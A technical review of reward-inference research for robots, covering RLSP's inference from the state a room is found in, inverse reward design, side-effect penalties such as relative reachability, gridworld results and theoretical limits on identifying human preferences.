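People seem to make inferences of this kind easily, and psychologists have tested them using gridworlds. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people in the United States 23 pictures of rooms, each drawn as a seven-by-seven grid. Each room had up to three doors, three corners that someone might have been heading for, and one small pile of cookie crumbs, and some also had walls. Participants used sliders to say which corner the person had wanted to reach and, if there was more than one door, which one they had come in by.

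The researchers compared the answers with a model much like RLSP's. This model adds up the paths the person could have taken, giving more weight to efficient ones, and assumes the crumbs could have fallen anywhere along the way. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the average answers, and they tended to be uncertain where people were unsure. A simpler model, which used features such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner and was fitted to the participants' own answers, reached a correlation of only 0.49.

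In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners at the ends of these paths had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's answers, which supports the idea that people infer the person's goal by reconstructing what happened. A third group had the harder task of judging from two piles of crumbs whether one person or two had been in the room, and the correlation between their answers and the model's fell to 0.76.

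The task closely resembles RLSP's, but it was easier because the instructions told participants that the person had gone directly to one of three corners. Participants didn't have to consider whether the person was wandering or wanted several things at once. The experiment is good evidence that people can reason backwards from a trace when they know how the person who left it behaves, but it can't show that the Boltzmann model describes how people behave in their own homes.

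People also rely on dynamics. In the review *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that even infants associate the creation of order with a person or other agent. But when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order, for example by rolling objects into a row, adults become less inclined to infer that anyone was there, and the tendency can even reverse.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to tasks other than walking. In one task, someone had been spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm went off, and participants judged from the abandoned blocks what the word was and which blocks the person had touched. Across this task and two kinds of gridworld, the answers of 200 participants agreed well with a model that samples possible pasts backwards from the observed state.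 The model needed only ten samples for each possible goal, whereas the earlier crumb model needed more than 300,000 for a seven-by-seven room.

The model from Chandra and colleagues also drops an assumption that RLSP needs, that the room is the result of a fixed number of steps, as though Alice had finished whatever she was doing just as the robot came in. Their model allows for pasts of any length and for a person who is only partway through a task. It can therefore handle half-spelled words, whereas a robot running RLSP would look for a reward under which Alice wanted to leave the word unfinished.

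## Vases, trains, apples and batteries: the experiments on initial states

A reward inferred from the state of a room is awkward to test. RLSP assumes that Alice arranged the room to suit herself, so the reward it infers will very likely rate the room as it stands at least as highly as any alternative. A robot that starts in that room and can do nothing will then usually do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the inferred reward as a correction to a faulty instruction. In nearly all of their gridworlds, the true reward includes something that the specified reward, the task given to the robot, leaves out. The robot plans with a combination of the two rewards it has:

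final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

The number λ sets how much weight the task gets. The score is the robot's expected true reward as a fraction of the maximum it could have earned.

### A literal agent and two penalties

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other policies. One, the literal agent, optimizes only the specified reward. The other two add a penalty for side effects to that reward, but neither infers Alice's preferences.

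The simpler of these, a *change penalty*, measures how far the current state's features are from those of the robot's starting state. Any difference reduces the reward, whatever caused it.

*Relative reachability* penalises the robot for closing off possibilities. It comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The robot compares its current state with a baseline, here the state it would be in if it had done nothing, and checks which states it could still reach from each:

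penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current state, s), 0)

In the version Shah and colleagues used, R is 1 if the robot can get to s in any number of steps and 0 if it can't. In a room with 25 cells and one vase, breaking the vase makes half of the 50 states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Walking across the room adds no penalty, because the robot can walk back.

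Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that grows with the damage. An older rule gave the maximum penalty whenever the robot could no longer return to the baseline, so it penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability does better, but its penalty levels off quickly. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, and the tenth vase adds less than 0.001. A robot that has already broken several vases therefore has little incentive to avoid breaking the rest.

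Penalties of this kind remain the standard approach to side effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that researchers in the field pick a baseline, often inaction, and penalise departures from it.

### What the robots did

In the room with a vase, the specified reward covers only the purple door, while the true reward also penalises broken vases. RLSP inferred a negative weight for broken vases and a small positive one for standing on carpet, because Alice's likely routes to her own door mostly crossed carpet. The robot walked around the vase. Both penalised robots also avoided it, since breaking a vase changes a feature and can't be undone.

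The second room adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The true reward now penalises broken trains too. This tests whether a method can distinguish the robot's effects from things that would happen anyway. The robot with the change penalty immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is and a running one keeps changing its location. If the distance between states is Euclidean, a train that has moved is about 1.41 from the starting state, because two features have changed (its old location and its new one), while a train broken at its starting place is only 1 away. Relative reachability avoided this mistake because the train would also have moved if the robot had done nothing. RLSP avoided it by giving no weight to the train's location, because the location didn't help to explain the state of the room.

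The apple environment has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The true reward is for harvesting apples, but the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the literal agent may do anything. Neither penalised robot picked any apples. RLSP inferred a positive weight for apples in the basket, a negative one for apples on trees and a small positive one for carrying an apple. Its robot harvested apples even though the last two weights are spurious. RLSP presumably inferred them because Alice had taken every apple in the basket from a tree and carried it there.

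The battery environment also requires the robot to act. Its train can't break, but it stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds the train running and one battery left. The true reward is for keeping the train running and being at the purple door. The specified reward includes both in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version.

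The literal agent solved the easy version, but in the hard one it let the train run down. Both penalties count using up a battery as a side effect, so the penalized agents solved the easy version only when the penalty was small, and never solved the hard one. RLSP solved both versions: its robot picked up the battery, waited at the purple door and left only to deliver the battery to the train. It had inferred that Alice wanted the train running and that she didn't want batteries, because her one visible action fits either preference almost equally well. The mistake about batteries is harmless here, but in a room with a bin, the same weights would reward the robot for throwing away spare batteries.

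In the last room, a vase stands directly on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's corner and her door. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and its robot broke the vase. The penalised robots went around it because their penalties don't depend on where Alice walked.

| Environment | Literal agent | Change penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP, Alice's start known | RLSP, start uncertain |
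|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

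### Why knowing less about Alice helped

For the last column, Shah and colleagues no longer told the robot where Alice had started or what the room had looked like then. The robot treated every possible starting state as equally likely, and this time it did not break the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase was now evidence that she cared about it.

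To illustrate the effect, suppose Alice makes a single trip, starting from either the corner or the purple door. From the corner, the path that breaks the vase earns her 10 points fewer than the safe path, and from the purple door it earns her 2 points more. The table gives the probability that the vase survives if she doesn't mind breaking it (weight 0) and if she does (weight −2).

| Where the robot thinks Alice started | Vase survives, weight 0 | Vase survives, weight −2 | Ratio |
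|---|---|---|---|
| The corner | 0.99995 | 0.99999 | 1.00004 |
| The purple door | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

The robot learns nothing from the intact vase if it knows that the human started in the corner. If it thinks she may have started at the door, the vase is weak evidence that she minds vases being broken, which can be enough to justify a short detour.

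The same averaging explains why uncertainty weakened the inference in the first room. Alice could have broken the vase there, but a robot learns less from finding the vase intact if it also considers starting points from which she had no chance to break it. RLSP therefore inferred a smaller penalty for broken vases in that room, and in the train room as well. It also put less weight on apples in the basket, since one or two of them might have been there before Alice began. But it no longer inferred a spurious liking for carpet, because many of the additional routes didn't cross any.

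Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting. A known start leaves only a few plausible pasts, and the robot draws overly strong conclusions from them. This explanation is convincing for the carpet but less so for the far-away vase. Alice did start in the corner, so the vase was uninformative, and a weight near zero was a fair summary of the evidence. The problem was that the robot planned with that single number and no measure of its uncertainty. When the start was uncertain, the robot counted the intact vase as evidence that Alice had avoided it on trips she never made. This produced the right behaviour because the true reward happened to penalise broken vases. If Alice had been indifferent, the robot would have made a pointless detour, though that mistake would do little harm.

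### Getting the length of the past wrong

Shah and colleagues also varied T, the assumed length of Alice's past, while leaving the room unchanged. They kept her starting state uncertain because, with a known start and the wrong T, often no possible past leads to the room the robot observes.

When the assumed past was too short, performance got worse. One or two actions could have served many different goals, so the robot learned little about what Alice wanted.

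When the robot assumed too long a past, the result depended on the kind of preference. It still inferred what it shouldn't do, because imagining Alice walking past the vase more times without breaking it only made it more careful. For apples, the extra time weakened the evidence that Alice wanted them. In the earlier example, where she picked two apples in five chances, the best estimate of an apple's value was 2.6. If the robot believes she had 50 chances, the estimate drops to about −0.2, as if she had picked them by accident. The problem is worse for batteries. If Alice had been acting for 100 steps, the only past consistent with the room is one in which she waited until step 98 to put the battery in, and hardly any reward explains that.

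Shah and colleagues report that performance was no worse than with the specified reward alone, and conclude that RLSP "does not hurt". They add that this may hold only in their gridworlds. People carry out long, multi-stage plans, and a robot that assumes too short a past might infer a bad reward from one stage.

### When the task and the room disagree

A task usually requires some change, but a reward inferred from the state of a room mostly favours leaving the room as it is. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room, where nothing suggests that Alice values tidiness, even if she has asked for the room to be tidied.

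When the robot adds the two rewards, its behavior depends on λ, the weight on the specified reward. Suppose Alice asks the robot to shelve the books on her floor, and the specified reward gives 1 point per book. From the state of the room, the robot infers a reward of −1 for each book moved and −8 for a broken vase. Breaking the vase would save enough time to shelve four more books. Each shelved book is worth λ − 1, so if λ is below 1, the robot leaves the books on the floor. If λ is between 1 and 3, it shelves books without breaking the vase. If λ is above 3, it breaks the vase because the four extra books are worth more than the 8 points it loses.

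Shah and colleagues tuned this trade-off for every method, including the penalties, so the tuning gave RLSP no advantage. But they could tune it against the true reward, which a designer who has written a faulty reward doesn't have. A value of λ that works in one room also may not work in another, because the size of the inferred weights depends on the assumed past and the prior.

They also tried a *Bayesian* combination, in which the robot's prior is a bell curve centred on the specified weights instead of on zero. The robot runs RLSP with this prior and uses the result as its final reward. This method assumes that Alice's own reward is probably close to the task she gave the robot, which is a weakness even though the method looks more principled than adding the two rewards. Alice had already arranged the room and set the task in order to change it, so her reward and the task should differ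 in predictable ways.

With λ = 1, both methods return the specified reward plus a correction that the prior keeps small. The additive method fits the correction alone to the observed state of the room, while the Bayesian method fits the sum of the correction and the specified reward. Suppose the robot's task is to go to the purple door, but Alice was heading for the black one. The Bayesian robot starts by assuming that Alice probably wanted the purple door, finds that she went elsewhere, and lowers the weight on the door it has to reach.

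Shah and colleagues compared the two methods in the vase, train and battery rooms by varying the width of the prior. In the apples room the specified reward is zero, so the methods are identical. An optimal planner often behaved the same way under both methods, so they also used noisier planners to reveal any differences. The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive one was slightly more robust. The additive method also works when the two rewards use different features.

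Two of the researchers returned to the problem with a colleague in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), which considers what a robot should believe when two rewards conflict and at least one must be wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. If the robot adds the two rewards together, it settles on one compromise and has no doubt about what she wants, so it has no reason to ask her. Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates a mixture of the behaviours that the two rewards lead to and then runs inverse reinforcement learning on the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of rewards whose behaviours lie between those of the two originals. The paper proves that following any reward in this range earns at least as much true reward as following the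 worse of the two originals.

The researchers tested seven ways of combining rewards in a small kitchen gridworld, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One test used a reward inferred by RLSP. Because a cake was already on the counter, RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 for cakes, compared with 1 in the specified reward. Six of the methods made another cake. The seventh did not, because it treated each reward as a noisy measurement of the true one, with a standard deviation of 1, which left a 22 percent chance that Alice dislikes cake. The inferred and specified rewards agreed in this test. In the tests where the rewards conflicted, the researchers wrote both by hand, so they never tested a conflict between a specified reward and one inferred from the initial state.

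None of the seven methods had all the desired properties, and some of these properties conflict. Suppose one reward strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both slightly favour pasta. If either reward may be right as a whole, the robot should make dough, which both cake and toast need. If each weight could be wrong separately, Alice might want neither cake nor toast, and the robot should save the flour in case she wants pasta. The robot can't tell from the rewards alone which of these is the case.

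Another idea from the original work is to split the inferred reward into Alice's own task, such as going to the black door, and the conditions she wants to preserve, such as unbroken vases. The robot would drop her task and keep the conditions. It can't tell from a single room where to make the split, but Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest learning this from several people with different tasks, or from one person whose task changes, since a dislike of broken vases would be common to all the tasks.

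### How fair the comparison was

RLSP did best overall, but two of its clearest wins came in tests that no penalty could have passed. In the apple room the specified reward is zero, so adding a penalty means the robot does best by standing still. In the hard battery case, the specified reward doesn't cover the battery. Penalties are meant to stop a robot from doing damage, so their failure to find useful tasks is only a weak criticism of them. Shah and colleagues aren't sure that a robot should look for such tasks, because it might carry out one it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

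The easy battery case is a better argument against the penalties, because a strong penalty stops the robot from keeping the train running, which it has been told to do. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that penalising change makes sense only if people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. RLSP makes the same assumption but uses it less crudely.

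A penalty aimed at harm can have a similar drawback. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that could do each other favours, some of which could harm a team that wasn't present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the agents also granted 70.5 percent of favours instead of 77.5, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

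The version of relative reachability that Shah and colleagues chose was among the best-performing in Krakovna and colleagues' own experiments. Those experiments used three gridworlds designed to expose bad incentives. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The robot can reach its goal just as quickly without disturbing the sushi, but when it measured reachability against the starting state, it took the dish off the belt because eaten sushi can't be restored. In another, the robot earned its reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Some versions of the penalty made it put the vase back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

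Krakovna and colleagues expected RLSP to interfere in worlds like the sushi restaurant, because it also uses the starting state as its reference. RLSP left the toy train running, which is partial evidence against this, but a train moving round a track is an easier case than a dish somebody is about to eat. Krakovna and colleagues also objected that RLSP relies on hand-picked features of the state. Lindner and Shah later addressed this limitation with a version that learns its features.

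Shah and colleagues ran relative reachability in their own rooms but never ran RLSP in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds. Shah explained that nobody has lived in those worlds. In the sushi restaurant, for example, the designers placed the dish on the belt. Shah expected RLSP to fail there but didn't consider this a flaw, because real homes have a history that those gridworlds leave out. A penalty meant to measure impact regardless of what people value should work in any world, but RLSP was not presented as that kind of penalty.

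This is a reasonable defence, since RLSP learns from the effects of past human actions and it would be odd to judge it in an environment where nobody has acted. But all the evidence for RLSP in these experiments comes from environments that its inventors built to satisfy its main assumption. They chose Alice's starting state, the state the robot finds and the features it can use, and in most of the tests they also told the robot where she had started. To their credit, they included the far-away vase to show a weakness.

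The defence also leaves the sushi question open. Answering it would require a restaurant that shows signs of what people did there earlier, perhaps a stack of empty plates from which the robot could infer that they want the sushi to be eaten. Shah expected that a version of RLSP with good features, a large enough model of the world and unlimited computing power could solve most of the penalty researchers' test cases in a realistic setting like this, but the 2019 experiments did not test this.

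## What both inferences assume and how they fail

IRD and RLSP were tested in worlds that their developers built, and those worlds satisfied the methods' assumptions. Real designers and real homes will often violate at least one of these assumptions. The two methods share most of them, which is easier to see when both methods are written in the same form.

### One formula for a written reward and a found room

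Jeon and colleagues describe both kinds of evidence as a *reward-rational choice*, meaning a choice that a roughly rational person makes from a set of options. Each option has to stand for some behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but can't score a tidy room or a line of code. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | reward) = e^(β × average reward of the behaviour c stands for) / sum of the same exponential over all options

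In IRD, the options are the proxy rewards the designer could have written, and each represents the behavior it would produce in the training environment. When the robot infers the objective from the state of a room it finds, the options are all the states the room could be in, and each represents the histories that could have led to it.

The shared form fits IRD exactly but RLSP only approximately. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts that lead to a state, so the sensible ones count most. Jeon and colleagues average the reward over those pasts, weighting them equally. Suppose Alice could have left the vase intact by taking a direct path worth 0 or an absurd detour worth −20, and the only path that breaks it is worth −2. With β = 1, RLSP gives an intact vase a probability of 0.88. Averaging the rewards gives it a score of −10 and a probability of 0.0003. I would therefore use the shared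 form to compare assumptions and RLSP's own formula for the inference.

Because the two inferences share a form, the robot can combine their evidence by multiplying the likelihoods of the written reward and the state of the room, provided the two are independent given what the person wants. For example, it could run IRD first and use the posterior as its prior when it observes the room.

For either inference to find what the person wants, six things have to be true, at least roughly:

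1. The true reward is among the candidates, in features the robot can measure.
2. The robot knows the circumstances of the choice, which are the training environment in IRD and the dynamics in RLSP.
3. The person makes the kind of mistakes that the model expects.
4. The robot knows which options the person had.
5. People were able to bring about the things they value.
6. The evidence comes from one person, whose preferences stay the same.

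### The true reward is among the candidates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give terrain recorded as amounts of red, green and blue as an example of a bad set of features. To see how bad, suppose the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow is red plus green, so any weighted sum of the colours obeys

value of target = value of grass + value of lava

If the designer values the target at +1 and grass at −0.2, lava has to be worth +1.2, which is more than the target. No candidate can give the target a higher value than grass and also penalise lava. Cautious planning doesn't help here because it relies on disagreement between the candidates about lava, and there is none.

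A richer set of candidates can fix this. If the robot also has a feature that equals 1 only when a cell is both red and green, the target's value can come from that feature. A training map with only grass and targets then doesn't constrain the weight on red, so the robot is again properly uncertain about lava.

But adding features gives a cautious robot more to be uncertain about, and with unlimited features RLSP can explain any room by inferring that Alice wanted exactly that room. Lindner and Shah replaced the hand-picked features with features learned from data. This removes some of the designer's work, but the learned features aren't guaranteed to match what people care about.

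### The robot knows the circumstances

Suppose a robot running RLSP can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It finds a dusty vase and concludes that Alice put the dust there. The table compares two hypotheses, that she is indifferent to dust and that she values a dusty vase at +5. Adding dust or wiping it off takes 3 points of effort, and she has one chance to do either.

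| What the robot believes | Vase is dusty, Alice indifferent | Vase is dusty, Alice likes dust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust appears only if Alice puts it there | 0.047 | 0.88 | 19 |
| Dust settles unless Alice wipes it off | 0.95 | 0.9997 | 1.05 |

One wrong fact about dust turns nearly worthless evidence into strong evidence for a preference that hardly anyone has.

IRD can fail in the same way if the robot is wrong about the training environment. If it wrongly believes that the designer tested her reward on a map with lava, it infers that she left out the penalty on purpose and concludes that lava is almost certainly not terrible, as in the earlier example with route C.

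In RLSP's defence, a robot can learn how dust behaves in other people's houses, just as it can learn how vases break, and Lindner and Shah showed that a program can learn the models it needs to simulate the past. It would be harder to recover a training environment that a designer only imagined.

### The person makes the expected mistakes

IRD treats a designer's mistakes as independent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation, because real designers can make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a designer prefers the detour (worth 1.3 to her) to the route across the grass (worth 0.8), but always forgets to mention grass. On each of several maps, her reward sends the robot across the lawn. If she could have written a reward for either route, and β = 10, the first map makes it 75 times as likely that she doesn't mind grass. After three maps, the factor is more than 400,000,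 because the robot counts one habit as three pieces of evidence. Lowering β to 1 only delays the error, since the factor reaches 17 after ten maps.

Inference from demonstrations has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people deviate from rationality systematically, and that repeated bad choices mislead a method that expects random noise.

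RLSP also wrongly assumes that Alice's plans ended when the robot arrived. Suppose the robot arrives the day before she moves house and finds ten packed boxes in the living room. If packing a box takes 2 points of effort and boxes are worth nothing to her, the probability that she packs ten is about 6 in 10 billion. If she values each box at 5 points, the probability is 0.6. The robot therefore infers that Alice values having boxes in her living room, and it might try to stop the movers from taking them.

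RLSP doesn't depend on this assumption, which comes from the model of human behaviour that Shah and colleagues used. That model suits demonstrations that have a clear end. A model in which Alice keeps acting after the robot arrives could explain the boxes as packing for the move, as long as the robot knows that people pack before moving and can represent "living in the new house".

More generally, a robot could learn from examples what people's systematic errors look like. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a program on behaviour paired with the rewards the person was pursuing, so nobody has to write down a model of the errors. They prove that with enough data the program infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows. The method requires that the people the program later observes behave like those in the training data.

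Their inputs are sequences of observations, not written rewards or single rooms. A version for designers would need many proxy rewards, each paired with a known true reward. That seems feasible, since Ratner and colleagues collected similar data by asking people to write rewards for a given path. A version for rooms would need many homes whose residents' preferences are already known, which sounds much harder.

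### The robot knows the person's options

Even a perfectly rational choice is misleading if the robot is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A plain packet with more peanuts cost less. Suppose the plain packet would be worth 5 to her and the flashy one 2. With β = 1, a robot that thinks she compared them gives her purchase a probability of 0.05. If she liked the packaging enough to value the flashy packet at 6, the probability would be 0.73. The robot therefore counts the purchase as 15-to-1 evidence that she likes flashy packaging, but the purchase reveals nothing about her preferences because she noticed only one option.

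Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of paths, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another. When both sets contained the best path overall, a robot whose set was too small tended to be overconfident, and one whose set was too large tended to be underconfident. The median loss of reward was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its route. Large losses occurred when the person didn't have the best path overall and each set also contained paths that the other lacked. The largest were about ten times those in the most similar conditions. In the worst case, the robot took the person's choice for the worst one available and learned the opposite of what she wanted.

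Even a simple mistake about which paths the person considered can mislead the robot. On a fifth grid, she considered only paths that end at the goal, since that is what "goal" means to most people, but the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. Her demonstration was long and crossed lava, and the robot wrongly inferred that she had considered and rejected a path that avoided lava but didn't end at the goal.

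They also prove that some of these mistakes cancel out. If the person would pick the same option from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse, the expected loss is zero, because the robot gains in one case what it loses in the other. The theorem uses the general formula for reward-rational choice, so it covers IRD. It also covers found rooms in Jeon and colleagues' version, but not in RLSP's. It assumes that the robot maximises expected reward, so it doesn't cover the cautious planner from Lavaland. Their experiments used only demonstrations.

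A robot that infers Alice's preferences from the state of a room might make the equivalent mistake about a burnt-out bulb in a high ceiling. If it assumes she could have changed the bulb, it may conclude that she likes the dark, when she might just not own a ladder. In IRD, the robot might assume that the designer could have penalised lava when her software had no term for it.

Asking questions largely solves this problem, because when a system asks the designer to choose between two reward functions, her options are exactly those two. A robot can also detect some errors by itself. If a person does something the robot's model rules out, the set of options it assumed the person had must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot then fall back on a safe policy.

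### People brought about what they value

Alice can't change the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere, so the air in her house would be the same whatever she wanted, and it gives a robot no evidence about how much she values oxygen. The atmosphere suits people because they evolved to live in it, not because they arranged it. With a prior centred on zero, RLSP leaves the weight on oxygen at zero, and a robot that plans with that weight would use up the oxygen for the smallest gain.

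The inference could go more badly wrong with carbon dioxide, because people have raised its level by burning fuel and a robot might infer that they wanted more of it. This is the same mistake as inferring that Alice likes carpet because her route to the door happened to cross some.

A written reward is equally uninformative about oxygen if nothing the robot did in training could affect it. But IRD keeps the whole posterior, so a cautious planner would avoid altering the air if the air is one of its features. Situations where people do control their oxygen supply provide better evidence. Watching people use diving equipment or an aircraft's emergency masks would quickly show that they value oxygen.

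This limits what a robot can learn from one house, especially about things so basic that nobody has ever had to arrange them.

### One person with settled preferences

Suppose Alice likes the bedroom window open and Bob likes it closed, and each changes it when passing. A robot that models a single resident will conclude that the resident wants the window however the last person left it. The room may also contain evidence of preferences that nobody still has, such as a cot for a child who is now at school.

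IRD has a similar problem, because several engineers may have edited the reward, each with different test cases in mind, and none of them may live with the robot. Jeon and colleagues warn that the relationship between designers' and users' objectives is unclear. Adapting to the user takes control away from the designer, which might be fine for a household robot but not for a car that has to obey safety constraints. Even accurate inference would not solve the problem of how to combine the preferences of everyone affected, which remains open.

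The assumption matters less if the robot is only looking for things to avoid. Alice and Bob disagree about the window, but presumably neither wants the vase broken.

### Preferences or irrationality?

However long the robot observes people, it still has to make assumptions about their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is that a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

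Alice's walk around the vase has at least three explanations. She may be rational and dislike breaking vases. She may like breaking vases but always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may walk that way out of habit and want nothing at all. The Boltzmann formula can express the second explanation because its predictions depend only on the product of β and the weights. A weight of −2 with β = 1 predicts the same behaviour as a weight of +2 with β = −1. IRD and RLSP rule out the second explanation by assuming that β is positive.

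Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the natural response, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work. The habit explanation only has to describe what Alice does. A reasonable explanation has to describe her preferences and biases in enough detail to produce the same behaviour, so it is usually more complex. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the reasonable one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. This result is less rigorous than the first because they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a "reasonable" language.

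A robot can't fully protect itself against this ambiguity either. Whatever it does, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about ordinary IRL, with a robot that knows the person's behaviour perfectly. The one-line proof carries over to IRD if the proxy counts as the behaviour, because a designer could write the same proxy whatever the true reward was. It also applies to RLSP, since a room that results from someone's behaviour can't give more information than the behaviour itself would. Nobody has proved the simplicity result for proxies or rooms, but negating both the planner and the reward works just as well there.

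Inference may still work, but a robot needs some assumptions about people that it can't learn by watching them. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions and could supply them.

### What a complete record of behaviour reveals

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a person's behaviour reveals about her objective when the robot's model of her is right, or nearly right. They assume the robot knows how she would act in every state, as if it had unlimited observations of her. They study three models of the person: one in which she always acts optimally, one in which she is Boltzmann-rational, and the maximum causal entropy model that RLSP uses, in which she also allows for her own future mistakes when she plans.

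| Assumed model | What behaviour reveals in the same environment | Modelling errors that keep the ranking of policies right | Modelling errors that keep the best policies right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | the best policies | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | her ranking of all policies | a wrong β | any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | her ranking of all policies | a wrong level of randomness | no simple description |

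The second column is encouraging because the many rewards that fit the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour all rank policies in the same way, so it doesn't matter which one the robot picks. The last column is also fairly encouraging for the Boltzmann model, since people can err in many ways as long as the best action remains their most common one. But a designer who always forgets grass doesn't meet even that condition.

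The guarantee no longer holds if the robot takes the inferred reward to an environment with different dynamics, even if the difference is slight and limited to a single state. Suppose a step onto the lawn leads to a dry patch half the time and a muddy one half the time. A reward of 0 for both outcomes averages to 0, and so does a reward of +100 for dry and −100 for muddy, so the robot can't tell from the person's behaviour which reward is correct. If the chance of a dry patch rises to 51 percent, the step is worth 0 under the first reward and +2 under the second, or −2 if the second reward's signs are reversed. Because the rewards could be arbitrarily large, no change in the dynamics is small enough to be safe. Changing the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count, has the same effect.

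The same weakness appears when the robot stays put but is slightly wrong about the dynamics or the person's discount factor. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that for all three models, no error in the dynamics or discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The dusty vase is an everyday example of this result.

Small errors in the robot's record of the behaviour can also reverse the preference it infers. Suppose a person cares very little which of two paths she takes. With a weight of +0.01 on one of them, she takes it 50.25 percent of the time, and with −0.01 she takes it 49.75 percent of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequency changes the sign of the inferred weight. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent, so it may help to assume that the person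 cares at least a certain amount.

These theorems consider the worst case over every conceivable reward function. They show that inference lacks a guarantee, not that it usually fails. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which wrong models of people led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones.

The theorems cover only ordinary IRL, so they don't apply directly to either gridworld method. RLSP uses one of the three models, but its input is a single room instead of a complete policy, so the positive results don't carry over. Some of the negative results do, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour also lead to the same room. However, RLSP is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features, and these can't express many of the strange rewards used in the proofs.

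IRD is further from the setting of these theorems, because its designer chooses among reward functions rather than actions. Only the approximation that treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations is a form of IRL, and even that uses the average behaviour in training, not a record of what the designer would do in every state. Lava is also a more basic failure than the ones in the theorems, where the robot fails even when every state in the new environment also existed in the old one.

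### Measuring what the evidence leaves open

If several rewards fit the evidence equally well, the robot can at least calculate how much that matters for its task. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take each reward that fits and measure how much worse each plan does than the best plan for that reward. They then choose the plan whose largest loss is smallest, and call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task.

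On the earlier test map with a short route through lava, this rule sends the robot through the lava, as did comparing each route with all the others. The uninformativeness is 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not want this behaviour, but the number is still useful. If the designer can't accept a loss of 6 points, a cleverer way of choosing between the two routes won't help, and the robot needs more evidence.

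Lazzati and Metelli's framework accepts any evidence that rules some rewards out completely. They discuss demonstrations and comparisons, but the framework also covers IRD and Jeon and colleagues' version of inference from the state in which a room is found, provided people always choose their best option. With a finite β, a bad choice is only unlikely, so no choice completely rules out a reward.

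### People who are still learning

Most of these models assume that the person already knows how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example, a viewer tries several genres of film before finding out that she likes thrillers. A program tries to infer her preferences from her choices, without data on how much she enjoys each film.

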